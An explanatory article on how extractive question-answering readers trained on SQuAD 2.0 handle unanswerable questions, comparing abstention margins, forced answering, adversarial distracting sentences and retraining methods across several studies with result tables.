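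Real use can differ from the benchmark by much more. Suppose a company tunes a reader on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, then uses it to answer questions about a product manual, only 10% of which are unanswerable. The odds that a question is unanswerable fall from 1 to 1/9, so τ should fall by about 2.2. If instead a search engine supplies the passages and 90% of them lack the answer, τ should rise by about 2.2, and the reader will give too many false answers if the company keeps the old τ.

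The share of unanswerable questions also affects which system scores higher. If only 10 of the 100 questions in the earlier example were unanswerable, and each system kept its HasAns and NoAns scores, the eager system would get 87 F1 and the cautious one 58. With 90 unanswerable questions, they would get 63 and 92.

This affected the choice of model in a small study, *Extracting Psychological Indicators Using Question Answering* (Pavlović, 2023). The models searched Reddit comments for sentences that indicated a given personality trait, and 73% of the validation questions were unanswerable. Pavlović varied the share of unanswerable questions in the training data.

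| | Trained with 33% unanswerable | Trained with 66% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| HasAns F1 | 83.7 | 72.1 |
| NoAns F1 | 82.8 | 92.8 |
| Overall F1, 73% unanswerable (reported) | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| Overall F1, 50% unanswerable (calculated) | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Overall F1, 10% unanswerable (calculated) | 83.6 | 74.2 |

The reader trained with more unanswerable questions had the highest reported F1, but it would lose that lead if fewer than about 54% of the questions were unanswerable. Pavlović rejected this reader because its lead depended on the unbalanced validation set. The individual scores are uncertain because Pavlović trained each reader only once and labeled the answers with an automatic similarity measure.

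Researchers in medical imaging face the same problem, since a disease may be much more common in one hospital than in another. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained classifiers for 30 tasks and changed the proportions of the classes in the test data. In the 24 tasks with two classes, cutoffs tuned on balanced data stopped being the best as the proportions changed. They propose estimating the new proportions and using them to readjust the model's probabilities, which requires no newly labelled images. For question answering, a developer could estimate the share of unanswerable questions by having a person check a random sample of real questions. With 200 questions, the estimate will usually be within about 7 percentage points of the true share.

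A new margin corrects for how many questions are unanswerable, but not for how hard they are to recognise. SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote their unanswerable questions while looking at the passage, whereas people who want information usually ask before they have seen the text. Asai and Choi found that Retro-Reader correctly classified 94.1% of SQuAD 2.0 questions as answerable or unanswerable. Other models scored 82.5% on Natural Questions and 79.4% on TyDi QA, though differences between the models may explain part of the gap. If real questions are harder to classify, the HasAns and NoAns scores will also change, and the developer will need labelled questions from actual use to measure them.

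## What does forcing an answer gain, and what does it lose?

Forcing a reader to answer cannot lower its score on answerable questions if the reader keeps the same spans, but it always reduces the score on unanswerable questions to zero. The gain depends on how many correct answers the reader had left out by abstaining. In 2023, Tran and colleagues measured the gain for three readers. Forcing added 5.5 to 10.1 points of F1 on ordinary passages and 14.4 to 17.1 points on passages with a distracting sentence.

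### How the experiment worked

The three readers were BERT, RoBERTa (BERT's design with longer pretraining on more text) and SpanBERT (a BERT variant pretrained to predict missing runs of words). Tran and colleagues trained a v1 copy of each on SQuAD 1.1 and a v2 copy on SQuAD 2.0.

Every question in the main test had an answer. The paper's counts imply about 5,900 questions, which fits the 5,928 answerable questions in the SQuAD 2.0 development set. Each model answered every question twice, first from the original passage and then from an "attacked" passage with a misleading sentence added at the end.

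A program wrote the misleading sentences, using a method close to one that Jia and Liang introduced in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. It replaced nouns and adjectives in the question with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, so that the altered question was about something else. It then made up an answer and combined the two into a statement. For example, one question is about the body of water to the east, which the passage identifies as the Colorado River. The added sentence names the body of water to the west as "Sea", so the correct answer doesn't change.

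Sentences like this rarely mislead people. In Jia and Liang's test, human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when the passage included one. But crowdworkers had corrected the grammar of those sentences and rejected the bad ones, whereas Tran and colleagues relied on the program alone. They read 100 of their sentences and judged 31 meaningless. One began "The unkind of company" because the program mistook the noun "kind" for an adjective. The scores under attack therefore show how readers handle crude distractions, and carefully written misleading text could affect them differently.

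### Free to abstain and forced to answer

Tran and colleagues first let the v2 models abstain whenever "no answer" was the most probable response, and then forced them to answer.

| F1 on answerable questions | v1 | v2, free to abstain | v2, forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original passages | 88.4 | 78.4 | 88.5 |
| BERT, attacked passages | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa, original passages | 91.5 | 84.8 | 91.4 |
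| RoBERTa, attacked passages | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT, original passages | 91.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| SpanBERT, attacked passages | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

When the v2 models were free to abstain, they scored lower than the v1 models in every comparison. RoBERTa and SpanBERT also lost more points under the attack as v2 models (about 27 each) than as v1 models (21 and 23). Training on unanswerable questions seemed to make the models worse at answering and no better at ignoring distractions.

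Forcing the models to answer reversed that result. Each v2 model scored within 0.2 points of its v1 counterpart on the original passages and beat it on the attacked passages, by 5.8 points for BERT, 4.6 for RoBERTa and 7.2 for SpanBERT.

Later work supports the first half of this result. In *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, Tran and Kretchmar (2024) trained the same three models on SQuAD 2.0 five times each and let them abstain. The averages on the original passages were 78.8, 85.0 and 86.0, almost the same as in 2023, and the averages under attack were one to three points lower. They did not repeat the forced test, so the evidence for the lead of the forced v2 models comes only from the 2023 experiment, although all three models showed it there.

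### Correct answers that turned into abstentions

To find out why the v2 models did so badly when free to abstain, Tran and colleagues compared each model's response to a question before and after the attack. They counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 50%.

| Share of answerable questions (%) | BERT v1 | BERT v2 | RoBERTa v1 | RoBERTa v2 | SpanBERT v1 | SpanBERT v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
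| Correct before and after | 60.4 | 53.2 | 67.7 | 57.1 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| Correct, then a wrong answer | 28.7 | 10.9 | 24.5 | 8.0 | 26.7 | 8.3 |
| Correct, then "unanswerable" | – | 14.7 | – | 20.5 | – | 20.1 |
| Not correct before the attack | 10.9 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 8.0 | 13.8 |

RoBERTa and SpanBERT changed a correct answer to "unanswerable" on about a fifth of all questions. In one example, the answer was "Nevada" and the added sentence contained the wrong answer "DartFord". RoBERTa v1 switched to "DartFord", and RoBERTa v2 to "unanswerable".

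The v2 models gave far fewer wrong answers under attack. The added sentence turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 25% to 29% of questions for the v1 models, but on only 8% to 11% for the v2 models. This does not raise the v2 models' F1. A user who would rather get no answer than a wrong one might well prefer RoBERTa v2 at 58.0 F1 to RoBERTa v1 at 70.5.

The last row of the table helps explain the scores on the original passages. Even before the attack, the v2 models failed on more questions than the v1 models, by 10.4 percentage points for BERT, 6.5 for RoBERTa and 5.8 for SpanBERT. Forcing the v2 models to answer raised their F1 by almost the same amounts (10.1, 6.6 and 5.5 points). They had apparently learned to find answers about as well as the v1 models, but scored lower because they abstained on some questions they could have answered.

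### Did the abstentions hide correct answers?

Tran and colleagues call the v2 models' advantage "hidden robustness" because the correct answer was often the second choice behind "unanswerable". They checked this on the questions that each v2 model had answered correctly before the attack but declined to answer after it.

| F1 on questions that went from correct to "unanswerable" | Number of questions | v2, second choice | v1, first choice |
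|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 871 | 42.5 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa | 1,212 | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| SpanBERT | 1,194 | 47.6 | 46.1 |

The v2 models' second choices were not clearly better than the v1 models' answers to the same questions, and two of the three v2 models did worse. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the v2 models, because it uses only questions on which the attack disrupted the v2 model, whether or not it also disrupted the v1 model.

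The abstentions were also partly justified. If most of the second choices were entirely right or wrong, forcing RoBERTa to answer the 1,212 questions it abstained on would produce roughly 540 correct answers and 670 wrong ones. F1 rises because correct answers add to the score and wrong ones don't lower it.

These questions account for about half of the F1 gained by forcing an answer under attack. For RoBERTa, they make up 20.5% of the test and average 44.7 F1 when the model must answer, so they contribute 9.2 of the 17.1 points. The share is similar for SpanBERT (9.6 of 16.9) and a little lower for BERT (6.2 of 14.4). The remaining points come from questions that the v2 model had not answered correctly before the attack. It presumably abstained on many of these both before and during the attack.

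But these questions do not explain why the forced v2 models beat the v1 models. Without these questions, the forced v2 models average about 74 F1 for BERT and 83 for the other two, compared with 67, 76 and 74 for the v1 models. The whole lead therefore comes from the other 80% to 85% of questions. The v2 models answered many of those correctly under attack without being forced, so much of their resistance to the misleading sentences was already visible in their unforced answers. It was hard to see in the total score because abstentions counted as failures.

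Models may gain this resistance by learning to detect small changes in wording, as SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions require. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* offers some independent support. It describes models that kept the same answer when the question's meaning changed, even though the answer should have changed too. Training that reduced this fault also made the models more robust to Jia and Liang's misleading sentences.

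Training on passages with two answers can also provide this benefit. In their 2024 paper, Tran and Kretchmar trained v1 models on data in which about 20% of the questions had a sentence with a second, made-up answer inserted into the passage, and they counted both answers as correct. For example, one passage names the convention through which the United Nations defined genocide in 1948, and the inserted sentence credits a "Resolution 46/3" instead. They argue that models trained on ordinary data learn to treat each passage as having only one possible answer, which makes a planted answer more disruptive.

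Under the same kind of attack, these v1 models, which had never seen an unanswerable question, scored 70.5 for BERT, 75.9 for RoBERTa and 75.1 for SpanBERT. The forced v2 models scored about the same, at 69.6, 75.1 and 75.8 respectively. The two sets of scores come from different experiments, but the comparison is reasonable because the ordinary v1 models' scores differed by at most 1.5 points between the two. A developer who wants a model that always answers and resists distractions can train it either way.

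### Results on other datasets

Tran and colleagues repeated the forced test on five datasets that the models had not seen in training: Natural Questions; HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two paragraphs; TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions; SearchQA, which pairs clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with web snippets; and NewsQA, which asks about news articles. The scores are averages over the three models.

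| F1 | v1, original | v2 forced, original | v1, attacked | v2 forced, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.6 | 59.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2 | 62.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
| SearchQA | 27.1 | 30.3 | 24.2 | 29.0 |
| NewsQA | 57.7 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 49.6 |
| HotpotQA | 65.1 | 58.6 | 46.1 | 43.2 |
| Average | 54.5 | 53.7 | 39.3 | 42.3 |

The forced v2 models did better than the v1 models under attack on four of the five datasets, by 2.9 to 5.2 points. The exception was HotpotQA, because of SpanBERT v2. It scored 14 points below SpanBERT v1 there both before and after the attack, so the misleading sentence did not cause the gap. BERT v2 and RoBERTa v2 beat their v1 counterparts on the attacked HotpotQA passages by 1.9 and 3.5 points.

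The forced v2 model scored higher under attack in 13 of the 15 pairings of a model with a dataset. One exception was RoBERTa on NewsQA, where v2 was slightly behind v1 on attacked passages (52.5 against 54.2). On SearchQA, most of the average v2 advantage comes from RoBERTa, whose v1 model scored only 22.8 even on the original, unattacked passages, 10 points below the v2 model.

This test did not include v2 models that were free to abstain, so it does not show how much they gained from forcing. *AGent* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023) allows a rough estimate. It tested six v2 models that could abstain, the same three and a larger version of each. These averaged 51.1 F1 on answerable HotpotQA questions and 44.3 on answerable Natural Questions, about 8 and 16 points below the three forced models, which averaged 58.6 and 59.8. The true gains are probably larger, because the group that could abstain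 included the larger models, which usually score higher.

Part of the gain on Natural Questions is doubtful, though. Both studies used a common shortened version of the dataset, which keeps only the answer paragraph from each Wikipedia page. *AGent* examined 100 of the supposedly answerable questions that RoBERTa v2 had declined to answer. In more than half (54% in the paper's table, 65% in its text), the paragraph lacked information needed to answer the question.

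One of these questions asks who dies in *The Lost City of Z*. The paragraph recounts the film's plot, including a death at the Battle of the Somme, but never mentions the title. Because nothing in the text connects this plot to the question, a careful reader would abstain and score 0. A reader forced to answer can get full credit by returning a name. That answer may be useful to someone who already knows the paragraph is about that film, but the paragraph alone does not support it.

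### Forcing a reader that works sentence by sentence

Tran and Kretchmar (2023), in *Single-Sentence Reader*, applied forcing to a different kind of reader, one that reads a passage one sentence at a time. They wanted to correct a bias in readers trained only on questions answered in the first sentence of the passage. Such readers averaged 91.1 F1 on similar test questions, but only 22.9 when the answer came later. In their method, another model first rewrites each sentence to make sense on its own. The reader then looks for an answer in each sentence separately and returns the most probable one.

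Most sentences in a passage do not contain the answer, so this reader has to recognise when a sentence lacks one. Adding unanswerable questions to its training raised F1 from 65.2 to 81.2 on questions whose answer is in the first sentence, and from 50.8 to 73.4 on the rest.

The reader could now also reject every sentence and return nothing, even though all the test questions had answers. One question asks when Levi's Stadium opened to the public. The relevant sentence says "the $1.2 billion stadium" opened in 2014 but does not name the stadium, so it may not seem to answer the question when read alone.

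Forcing raised the average scores to 85.4 and 76.8, and all six models in the study improved on both kinds of question. This improvement was not guaranteed, because the forced version considers the best span from every sentence, including sentences that the reader would otherwise have declined. A wrong span from one of those could replace a correct answer from another sentence.

### The cost on unanswerable questions

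The three v2 models in the 2023 robustness study scored 72.2 (BERT), 81.7 (RoBERTa) and 76.4 (SpanBERT) on unanswerable questions when allowed to abstain, but would all score 0 if forced to answer.

Whether forcing raises or lowers the total score therefore depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. Let u be that share, let g be the F1 that forcing gains on answerable questions, and let N be the NoAns score of the reader when it is free to abstain. Forcing gains g on a share 1 − u of the questions and loses N on a share u, so it raises the total if

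(1 − u)g > uN,

which is the same as

u < g/(g + N).

The right-hand side is the break-even share. For RoBERTa on the original passages, g is 91.4 − 84.8 = 6.6 and N is 81.7, so the share is 6.6/88.3, or about 7%. The same calculation works for attacked passages, where the misleading sentence lowered the NoAns scores only slightly.

| | Gain g, original | NoAns score N, original | Break-even share, original | Gain g, attacked | NoAns score N, attacked | Break-even share, attacked |
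|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.1 | 72.2 | 12% | 14.4 | 69.3 | 17% |
| RoBERTa | 6.6 | 81.7 | 7% | 17.1 | 77.9 | 18% |
| SpanBERT | 5.5 | 76.4 | 7% | 16.9 | 75.3 | 18% |

The paper does not report break-even shares. The percentages here are calculated from its separate tables for answerable and unanswerable questions, and they are approximate because the tables' question sets differ slightly.

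On ordinary text, forcing RoBERTa or SpanBERT to answer every question lowers the total score if more than about one question in 14 is unanswerable. For BERT, the threshold is about one in eight, mainly because it withheld more correct answers when allowed to abstain. The figures under attack are higher, but they apply when every passage contains a misleading sentence. Real documents probably fall in between, since many contain a few details that resemble the answer.

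Half the questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable, which is far above all of these shares. At that level, RoBERTa would score about 83 if free to abstain and 46 if forced to answer. The *AGent* scores suggest break-even shares of roughly 8% for HotpotQA and 20% for Natural Questions, but those estimates combine different groups of models and are much less certain.

Two settings with equal F1 can differ in how useful they are to a user. Suppose RoBERTa receives 1,000 questions and 75 are unanswerable, which is almost exactly its break-even share. Its F1 is about 84.6 whether it is free to abstain or forced to answer. It gives false answers to about 14 of the 75 when it can abstain and to all 75 when forced, but forcing also produces more correct answers to the other 925 questions. These effects cancel out only because F1 counts a false answer as one lost point, however much harm it does.

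A developer who expects few unanswerable questions can also keep the option to abstain but lower the margin τ below 0, the value the v2 models used when free to abstain. The best margin scores at least as well as either τ = 0 or complete forcing, so the case for removing abstention altogether is weaker than the break-even shares suggest.

### Was forcing a fair test?

Tran and colleagues forced the v2 models to answer so that the comparison with the v1 models would be fair, since only the v2 models could abstain and lose points by doing so. Removing that option is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether training on unanswerable questions harms a model's ability to find answers. The forced scores suggest that this training does little harm on ordinary passages and helps on attacked ones.

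The comparison is less useful for choosing a reader to deploy. The researchers could force an answer to every question because they had selected questions with answers, and they limit their claim to "settings with only answerable questions". A deployed system usually receives both answerable and unanswerable questions, without labels. In *Single-Sentence Reader*, Tran and Kretchmar acknowledge that forcing removes a reader's ability to recognise unanswerable questions, and they advise weighing this carefully in real applications.

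The best scores from the two settings should not be combined. RoBERTa v2 scored 91.4 on answerable questions when forced to answer and 81.7 on unanswerable questions when allowed to abstain. These scores average 86.6, but neither setting reaches that on an even mix of questions. To get both scores at once, the system would have to know which questions to force, so it would need to judge whether each passage contains an answer, and forcing removes that judgement.

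## Why do readers abstain on questions they could answer, and does retraining help?

When a distracting sentence made the v2 models abstain, the correct answer was still in the passage and was often their second choice. Tran and colleagues suggested that the models had learned a shortcut from SQuAD 2.0. According to this hypothesis, a v2 model finds the sentence that shares the most words with the question and relies mainly on it to decide whether the question is answerable. If that sentence contradicts the question, the model abstains, even when another sentence contains the answer.

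The shortcut would work well on SQuAD 2.0 itself, where many unanswerable questions match one sentence of the passage except for a word or two. A model that compares the question with only that sentence will usually be right. Presumably few training passages have one sentence that contradicts the question and another that answers it, so training rarely penalizes the model for ignoring the rest of the passage.

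### The negation test

To test the hypothesis, Tran and colleagues wrote a program that adds a sentence contradicting the question. It puts "not" before the first adjective in the question, replaces names and numbers in the answer with similar ones, and combines the two into a statement. For example, the correct answer to the question of what choice is typically left independent to maintain a level of abstraction is "encoding". The added sentence describes a "base64 choice" that is "typically left not independent", so "encoding" is still the correct answer.

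F1 fell by 57 to 61 points for the v2 models, which could abstain. The 2023 paper seems to have swapped the figures for BERT and RoBERTa in this test, because their scores on the original passages don't match those elsewhere in the paper. Tran and Kretchmar repeated the test in 2024, and their five-run averages are more reliable.

| F1 on answerable questions | Original passages | With a distracting sentence | With a negated sentence |
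|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.8 | 52.2 | 27.5 |
| RoBERTa | 85.0 | 56.1 | 30.9 |
| SpanBERT | 86.0 | 57.9 | 30.7 |
| Average | 83.3 | 55.4 | 29.7 |

In the 2023 experiment, 38% to 45% of all questions, depending on the model, went from a correct answer to "unanswerable", at least about twice the share that did so with an ordinary distracting sentence. Another 18% to 23% went from a correct answer to a wrong one. The hypothesis predicts the abstentions. The wrong answers may also fit it if the models relied on the added sentence and missed the "not", but the paper does not report which spans they returned.

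Of 100 added sentences that the team read, 43 were fluent, 49 were clumsy but meaningful and 8 were meaningless. A bigger weakness is that neither study gave the negation test to v1 models or forced the v2 models to answer. Many of the errors were wrong answers rather than abstentions, so some of the loss would probably remain if the models could not abstain.

Spelling mistakes can have a similar effect. *AGent* added typing errors to up to four words of each question, as in "What Souh African law recongized two typ es of schools?" F1 fell from 92.2 to 71.9 for the v1 RoBERTa model and from 86.1 to 56.8 for the v2 model. The v2 model lost nine points more, probably because it treated some misspelled words as a mismatch with the passage and abstained.

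### Why attacks on unanswerable questions look harmless

When Tran and colleagues added distracting sentences to the passages of unanswerable questions, many of the v2 models' individual responses changed. The models appeared to resist the attack because their NoAns scores fell by only 1 to 4 points.

| Share of unanswerable questions (%) | BERT | RoBERTa | SpanBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained before and after | 61.8 | 71.8 | 65.2 |
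| Abstained, then gave a false answer | 10.4 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Gave a false answer, then abstained | 7.4 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Gave a false answer before and after | 20.4 | 11.1 | 13.5 |

BERT lost 10.4 points on questions that it had correctly declined and regained 7.4 on questions that it had answered falsely, so its total hardly moved. (RoBERTa's figures here imply a net loss of 2.7 points, not the 3.8 reported, so the paper's tables don't quite agree.)

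The new abstentions are correct, but the models may have reached them for the wrong reason. The added sentence contradicts the question, which would trigger an abstention if the model uses the shortcut, but it is no evidence that the rest of the passage lacks an answer. Some responses would probably change after any edit to the passage, because the best span and "no answer" have nearly equal scores.

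The attack turned 12% to 15% of the correct abstentions into false answers, and 27% to 43% of the false answers into abstentions. The losses still slightly outnumbered the gains because the models started with many more correct abstentions than false answers. Comparing only the NoAns scores before and after an attack shows the small net drop but misses most of these changes.

### A loss function without a "no answer" span

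Tran and Kretchmar blamed two features of the usual training method and changed both. BERT's rule treats an unanswerable question as if its answer were a span at the CLS token, and the training data gives each question at most one answer.

Their new loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise, has two parts. Suppose the input has n tokens, sₖ is the start score of token k, and pₖ is the probability that the softmax gives it. The first part is

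L_QA = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ,

with a matching sum for the end scores. If the question is answerable, the label yₖ is 1 for the correct start and 0 for every other token, as in ordinary training. If it is unanswerable, every token gets the label 1/n. The loss is then lowest when all tokens are equally probable, so no token stands for "no answer".

Equal probabilities are not enough to make a reader abstain, because the scores could all be 5 or all be −5. The second part of the loss sets the level with the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which converts each score into a probability without reference to the other tokens:

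L_Tag = −Σₖ [yₖ log σ(sₖ) + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − σ(sₖ))].

Again there is a matching sum for the end scores. In this part, every label for an unanswerable question is 0, so training pushes all the scores down. The total loss is 2L_QA + L_Tag, and the reader abstains if

max (sᵢ + eⱼ) < 0.

The two parts could conflict, because L_QA raises the score of any token whose probability is below 1/n. Tran and Kretchmar showed that L_Tag wins whenever a score is zero or higher. For an unanswerable question, the slope of the total loss with respect to sₖ is

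2(pₖ − 1/n) + σ(sₖ).

The first term is always greater than −2/n, which is about −0.005 for their inputs of 384 tokens. If sₖ is at least 0, the second term is at least 0.5, so the slope is positive and training lowers the score.

The new rule is like that of Levy and colleagues, but its threshold is 0 instead of 2b. A fixed threshold works only if span scores are comparable across passages, and L_Tag trains the reader to produce such scores.

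### Adding a second answer

The other change was to add made-up second answers to the training passages, as in the experiment with v1 models, again for about 20% of the answerable questions. To find plausible answers, Tran and Kretchmar paired each question with ten other passages and ran the pairs through ten models trained on SQuAD 2.0. They took the span that the models returned most often, provided it had little overlap with the real answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then turned the question and the span into a statement, which the researchers inserted at a random sentence break in the original passage.

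This trains the reader on passages in which more than one sentence bears on the question. It also trains the reader on false statements, so Tran and Kretchmar tested whether the reader would return the made-up answers when no statement supported them. They replaced each inserted statement with the answer phrase alone. F1 was 78.4, compared with 78.8 on the original passages, so the reader seldom returned the phrase when nothing connected it to the question.

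### What each change achieved

The table gives average F1 for BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, all trained on SQuAD 2.0 and free to abstain.

| | Default training | New loss only | New loss and second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HasAns, original passages | 83.3 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| HasAns, distracting sentence | 55.4 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
| HasAns, negated sentence | 29.7 | 26.3 | 62.0 |
| NoAns, original passages | 76.1 | 79.7 | 81.1 |

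The second answers produced all of the improvement under attack. The new loss alone lowered scores under attack by about three points, and adding the second answers then raised them by 16 points with a distracting sentence and 36 with a negated one. This supports the shortcut hypothesis, because training on several relevant sentences helped most where a single misleading sentence had lowered scores the most.

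On ordinary passages, retraining lowered HasAns by 4.9 points and raised NoAns by 5.0, so their mean barely changed, from 79.7 to 79.8. The false-answer rate fell from 23.9% to 18.9%. The rise in NoAns suggests that the readers abstained more often in general, but the paper does not report how much of the HasAns loss came from abstentions and how much from worse spans.

A developer could get a similar trade-off without retraining by raising the margin τ of an ordinary v2 model, but Tran and Kretchmar did not compare the two methods. The new loss alone lowered scores on answerable questions and raised them on unanswerable ones, which looks much like the effect of a stricter margin. But a stricter margin can't explain the gains under attack, because all the attacked questions have answers, so more abstentions could only have lowered those scores.

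Retraining also provides much of the improvement that forced answering does when a distracting sentence is added. In that setting, the v2 models from 2023 averaged 73.5 F1 when forced to answer, while the retrained models averaged 68.5 and could still abstain on unanswerable questions. These scores come from separate experiments, so the difference is approximate.

The gains may be smaller on real documents, because the retrained models had practised on sentences much like those in the test. The program that attacks a passage and the method that adds a second answer both turn a question and a false answer into a statement and insert it into the text. Results also varied between models. With a negated sentence, SpanBERT reached 70.6 and BERT 49.5.

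Using a larger model can also reduce over-abstention. *FQuAD2.0* (2021), a French counterpart of SQuAD 2.0, compares two sizes of the French language model CamemBERT. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data lowered F1 on answerable questions from 88.1 to 82.5 for the base model, but only from 91.8 to 90.1 for the large one. The reported precision and recall imply that the base model abstained on about 8% of answerable questions and the large model on about 4%. The large model also had a lower false-answer rate, 27% compared with 50%, so its lower abstention rate was not simply due to a greater tendency to answer.

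### Simple questions that SQuAD 2.0 does not prepare readers for

Readers trained on SQuAD 2.0 can also answer questions that they should decline. *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2021) introduces ACE-whQA, a test made up of questions about where or when an event happened. Each passage is a single sentence or fragment, such as "John was born in New York."

Half of the unanswerable questions are "competitive", which means that the sentence contains something of the right type. "Where did John marry?" is competitive because the sentence mentions New York, which is a place. The others are "non-competitive" and should be easy. One example is "When was John born?", since the sentence contains no date or time.

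Sulem and colleagues trained the large version of BERT on SQuAD 2.0. The models in the second and third columns of results first learned textual entailment, the task of judging how one sentence relates to another. The three-label version distinguishes sentences that follow from the text, contradict it, or do neither. The two-label version only separates contradictions from everything else.

| F1 | SQuAD 2.0 only | Three-label entailment first | Two-label entailment first |
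|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 78.4 | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| ACE-whQA, competitive | 20.8 | 46.4 | 26.0 |
| ACE-whQA, non-competitive | 28.5 | 75.6 | 47.2 |
| ACE-whQA, answerable | 62.4 | 71.7 | 78.1 |

The model trained only on SQuAD 2.0 gave false answers to more than 70% of the non-competitive questions. A reader that abstains when it finds a contradiction would do this. For example, "John was born in New York" doesn't say when John was born, but it doesn't contradict the question either.

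The entailment results fit this explanation. Training with all three labels teaches a model that a text can leave a matter open, and it improved the non-competitive score by 47 points, compared with 19 points without the third label. But the two-label model scored higher on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, so a developer using that benchmark to choose between the two would probably have picked the one that gave more false answers on ACE-whQA.

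The problem may be less severe than these figures suggest. Tran and Kretchmar's default models, which were smaller but had five training runs each, averaged 60.8 on the non-competitive questions and 40.2 on the competitive ones. Their new method raised these scores to 78.3 and 54.4. The score on answerable questions barely changed (from 66.5 to 66.3), so the method did more than trade one kind of error for another. Most of the improvement came from SpanBERT, and BERT became slightly worse on the competitive questions.

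### From written questions to mismatched passages

A search system usually starts with a question and then finds a passage that may or may not answer it. The *AGent* paper imitates this by pairing SQuAD 1.1 questions with the wrong paragraphs.

A search program first matched each question with ten similar paragraphs other than its own, which produced 975,520 pairs. Tran and colleagues then ran six models on these pairs and kept those for which at least two models returned an answer. A final filter removed pairs in which the new paragraph might contain a correct answer. Three experts checked 100 of the remaining 50,404 questions and found that 6% were answerable, about the same error rate as in SQuAD 2.0.

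The team trained six readers on each kind of question and tested them on both kinds, as well as on other datasets.

| Average F1 of six readers | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD AGent |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| SQuAD AGent, unanswerable | 49.4 | 81.4 |
| Natural Questions, unanswerable | 60.6 | 78.7 |
| SQuAD, answerable | 84.6 | 87.0 |

Readers trained on one kind of unanswerable question did badly on the other. Those trained on SQuAD 2.0 gave false answers to about half of the AGent questions, and those trained on AGent did so for 70% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. AGent includes only pairs that had already misled some models, which partly explains the first result but cannot explain the second.

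The AGent readers had an 18-point advantage on Natural Questions, where the questions are real search queries. This suggests that training on mismatched passages prepares a reader for search better than training on questions written to deceive. However, the six readers' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 13 points in each group.

More training on SQuAD 2.0 seems to make the problem worse. Tran and Kretchmar measured RoBERTa's NoAns scores over three passes through the data. With the default loss, the score rose on SQuAD 2.0 but fell on AGent. With their own method, the gap between the two scores stayed roughly constant.

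By the end of training, the three default models averaged 47.3 on AGent. The new loss raised this average to 61.7, and adding the second answers raised it to 65.7. In the paper's text, Tran and Kretchmar attribute the full 18.4-point gain to the loss, but the loss accounts for only 14.4 points of it. The method helped models trained on AGent less, raising their score on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions only from 27.4 to 34.1. Tran and Kretchmar did not train any models on both kinds of question together.

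AGent training does not remove the sensitivity to misleading text either. With default training, a negated sentence lowered these models' F1 on answerable questions from 86.2 to 42.8. This drop is smaller than that of SQuAD 2.0 models, but it shows that altered wording in the training questions is not the only cause. Spelling errors lowered an AGent-trained RoBERTa's score from 88.6 to 34.5, a larger drop than they caused in the v2 model.

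### Questions from people who want to know the answer

Asai and Choi trained a classifier to judge answerability from the question alone, and it was right for 72.7% of Natural Questions and 63.0% of SQuAD 2.0. Readers that also saw the passage did about 10 points better on Natural Questions and 31 points better on SQuAD 2.0. Even allowing for differences between the readers, a gap this large suggests that judging answerability depends much more on comparing the question with the passage in SQuAD 2.0 than in Natural Questions.

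Among 450 unanswerable items examined from Natural Questions, 38% had questions too vague or badly formed to have a definite answer. Another 25% were straightforward factual questions paired with a page that lacked the answer, and 20% needed a longer explanation than any single paragraph gave. In 8%, the page contained the answer but the annotators had missed it.

The reader wrongly judged only 7% of the vague questions to be answerable, but 24% of the factual ones. For example, it answered "who sang the song angel of my life" with "Billy Joel", because the page was about a different song called "My Life". Nothing on the page contradicts the question, and the shared words make the wrong answer look plausible.

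Some of the reader's shortfall on natural questions comes from disagreement over which questions are answerable. Pairs of human annotators agreed on whether a Natural Questions item was answerable only 78.9% of the time, below the reader's accuracy of 82.5%.

Abstention can also transfer badly to questions of the same kind in another language, even when the ability to find answers transfers well. *FQuAD2.0* reports a test of the large version of XLM-R, a multilingual model, on French questions after training only on the English SQuAD 2.0. Adding French training data did not improve the model's F1 on answerable questions (87.8 before, 87.2 after), but it raised the F1 for identifying unanswerable questions from 68.1 to 81.9.

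### Is the signal missing, or is the threshold wrong?

A reader can fail on new questions because it can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, or because its threshold for abstaining is too high or too low. Recent studies of large language models help separate these causes by using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict answerability from a model's internal activations.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained probes on SQuAD 2.0 using Google's Gemma 2. The probes were about 90% accurate on SQuAD, but their accuracy elsewhere ranged from high on simple equations to poor on questions about celebrities. Probes trained on yes/no questions with mismatched passages often did considerably worse. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) likewise reports that earlier classifiers often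 fail on new datasets. According to Zhang and colleagues, adjusting the threshold in that work improved transfer without changing what the classifier had learned.

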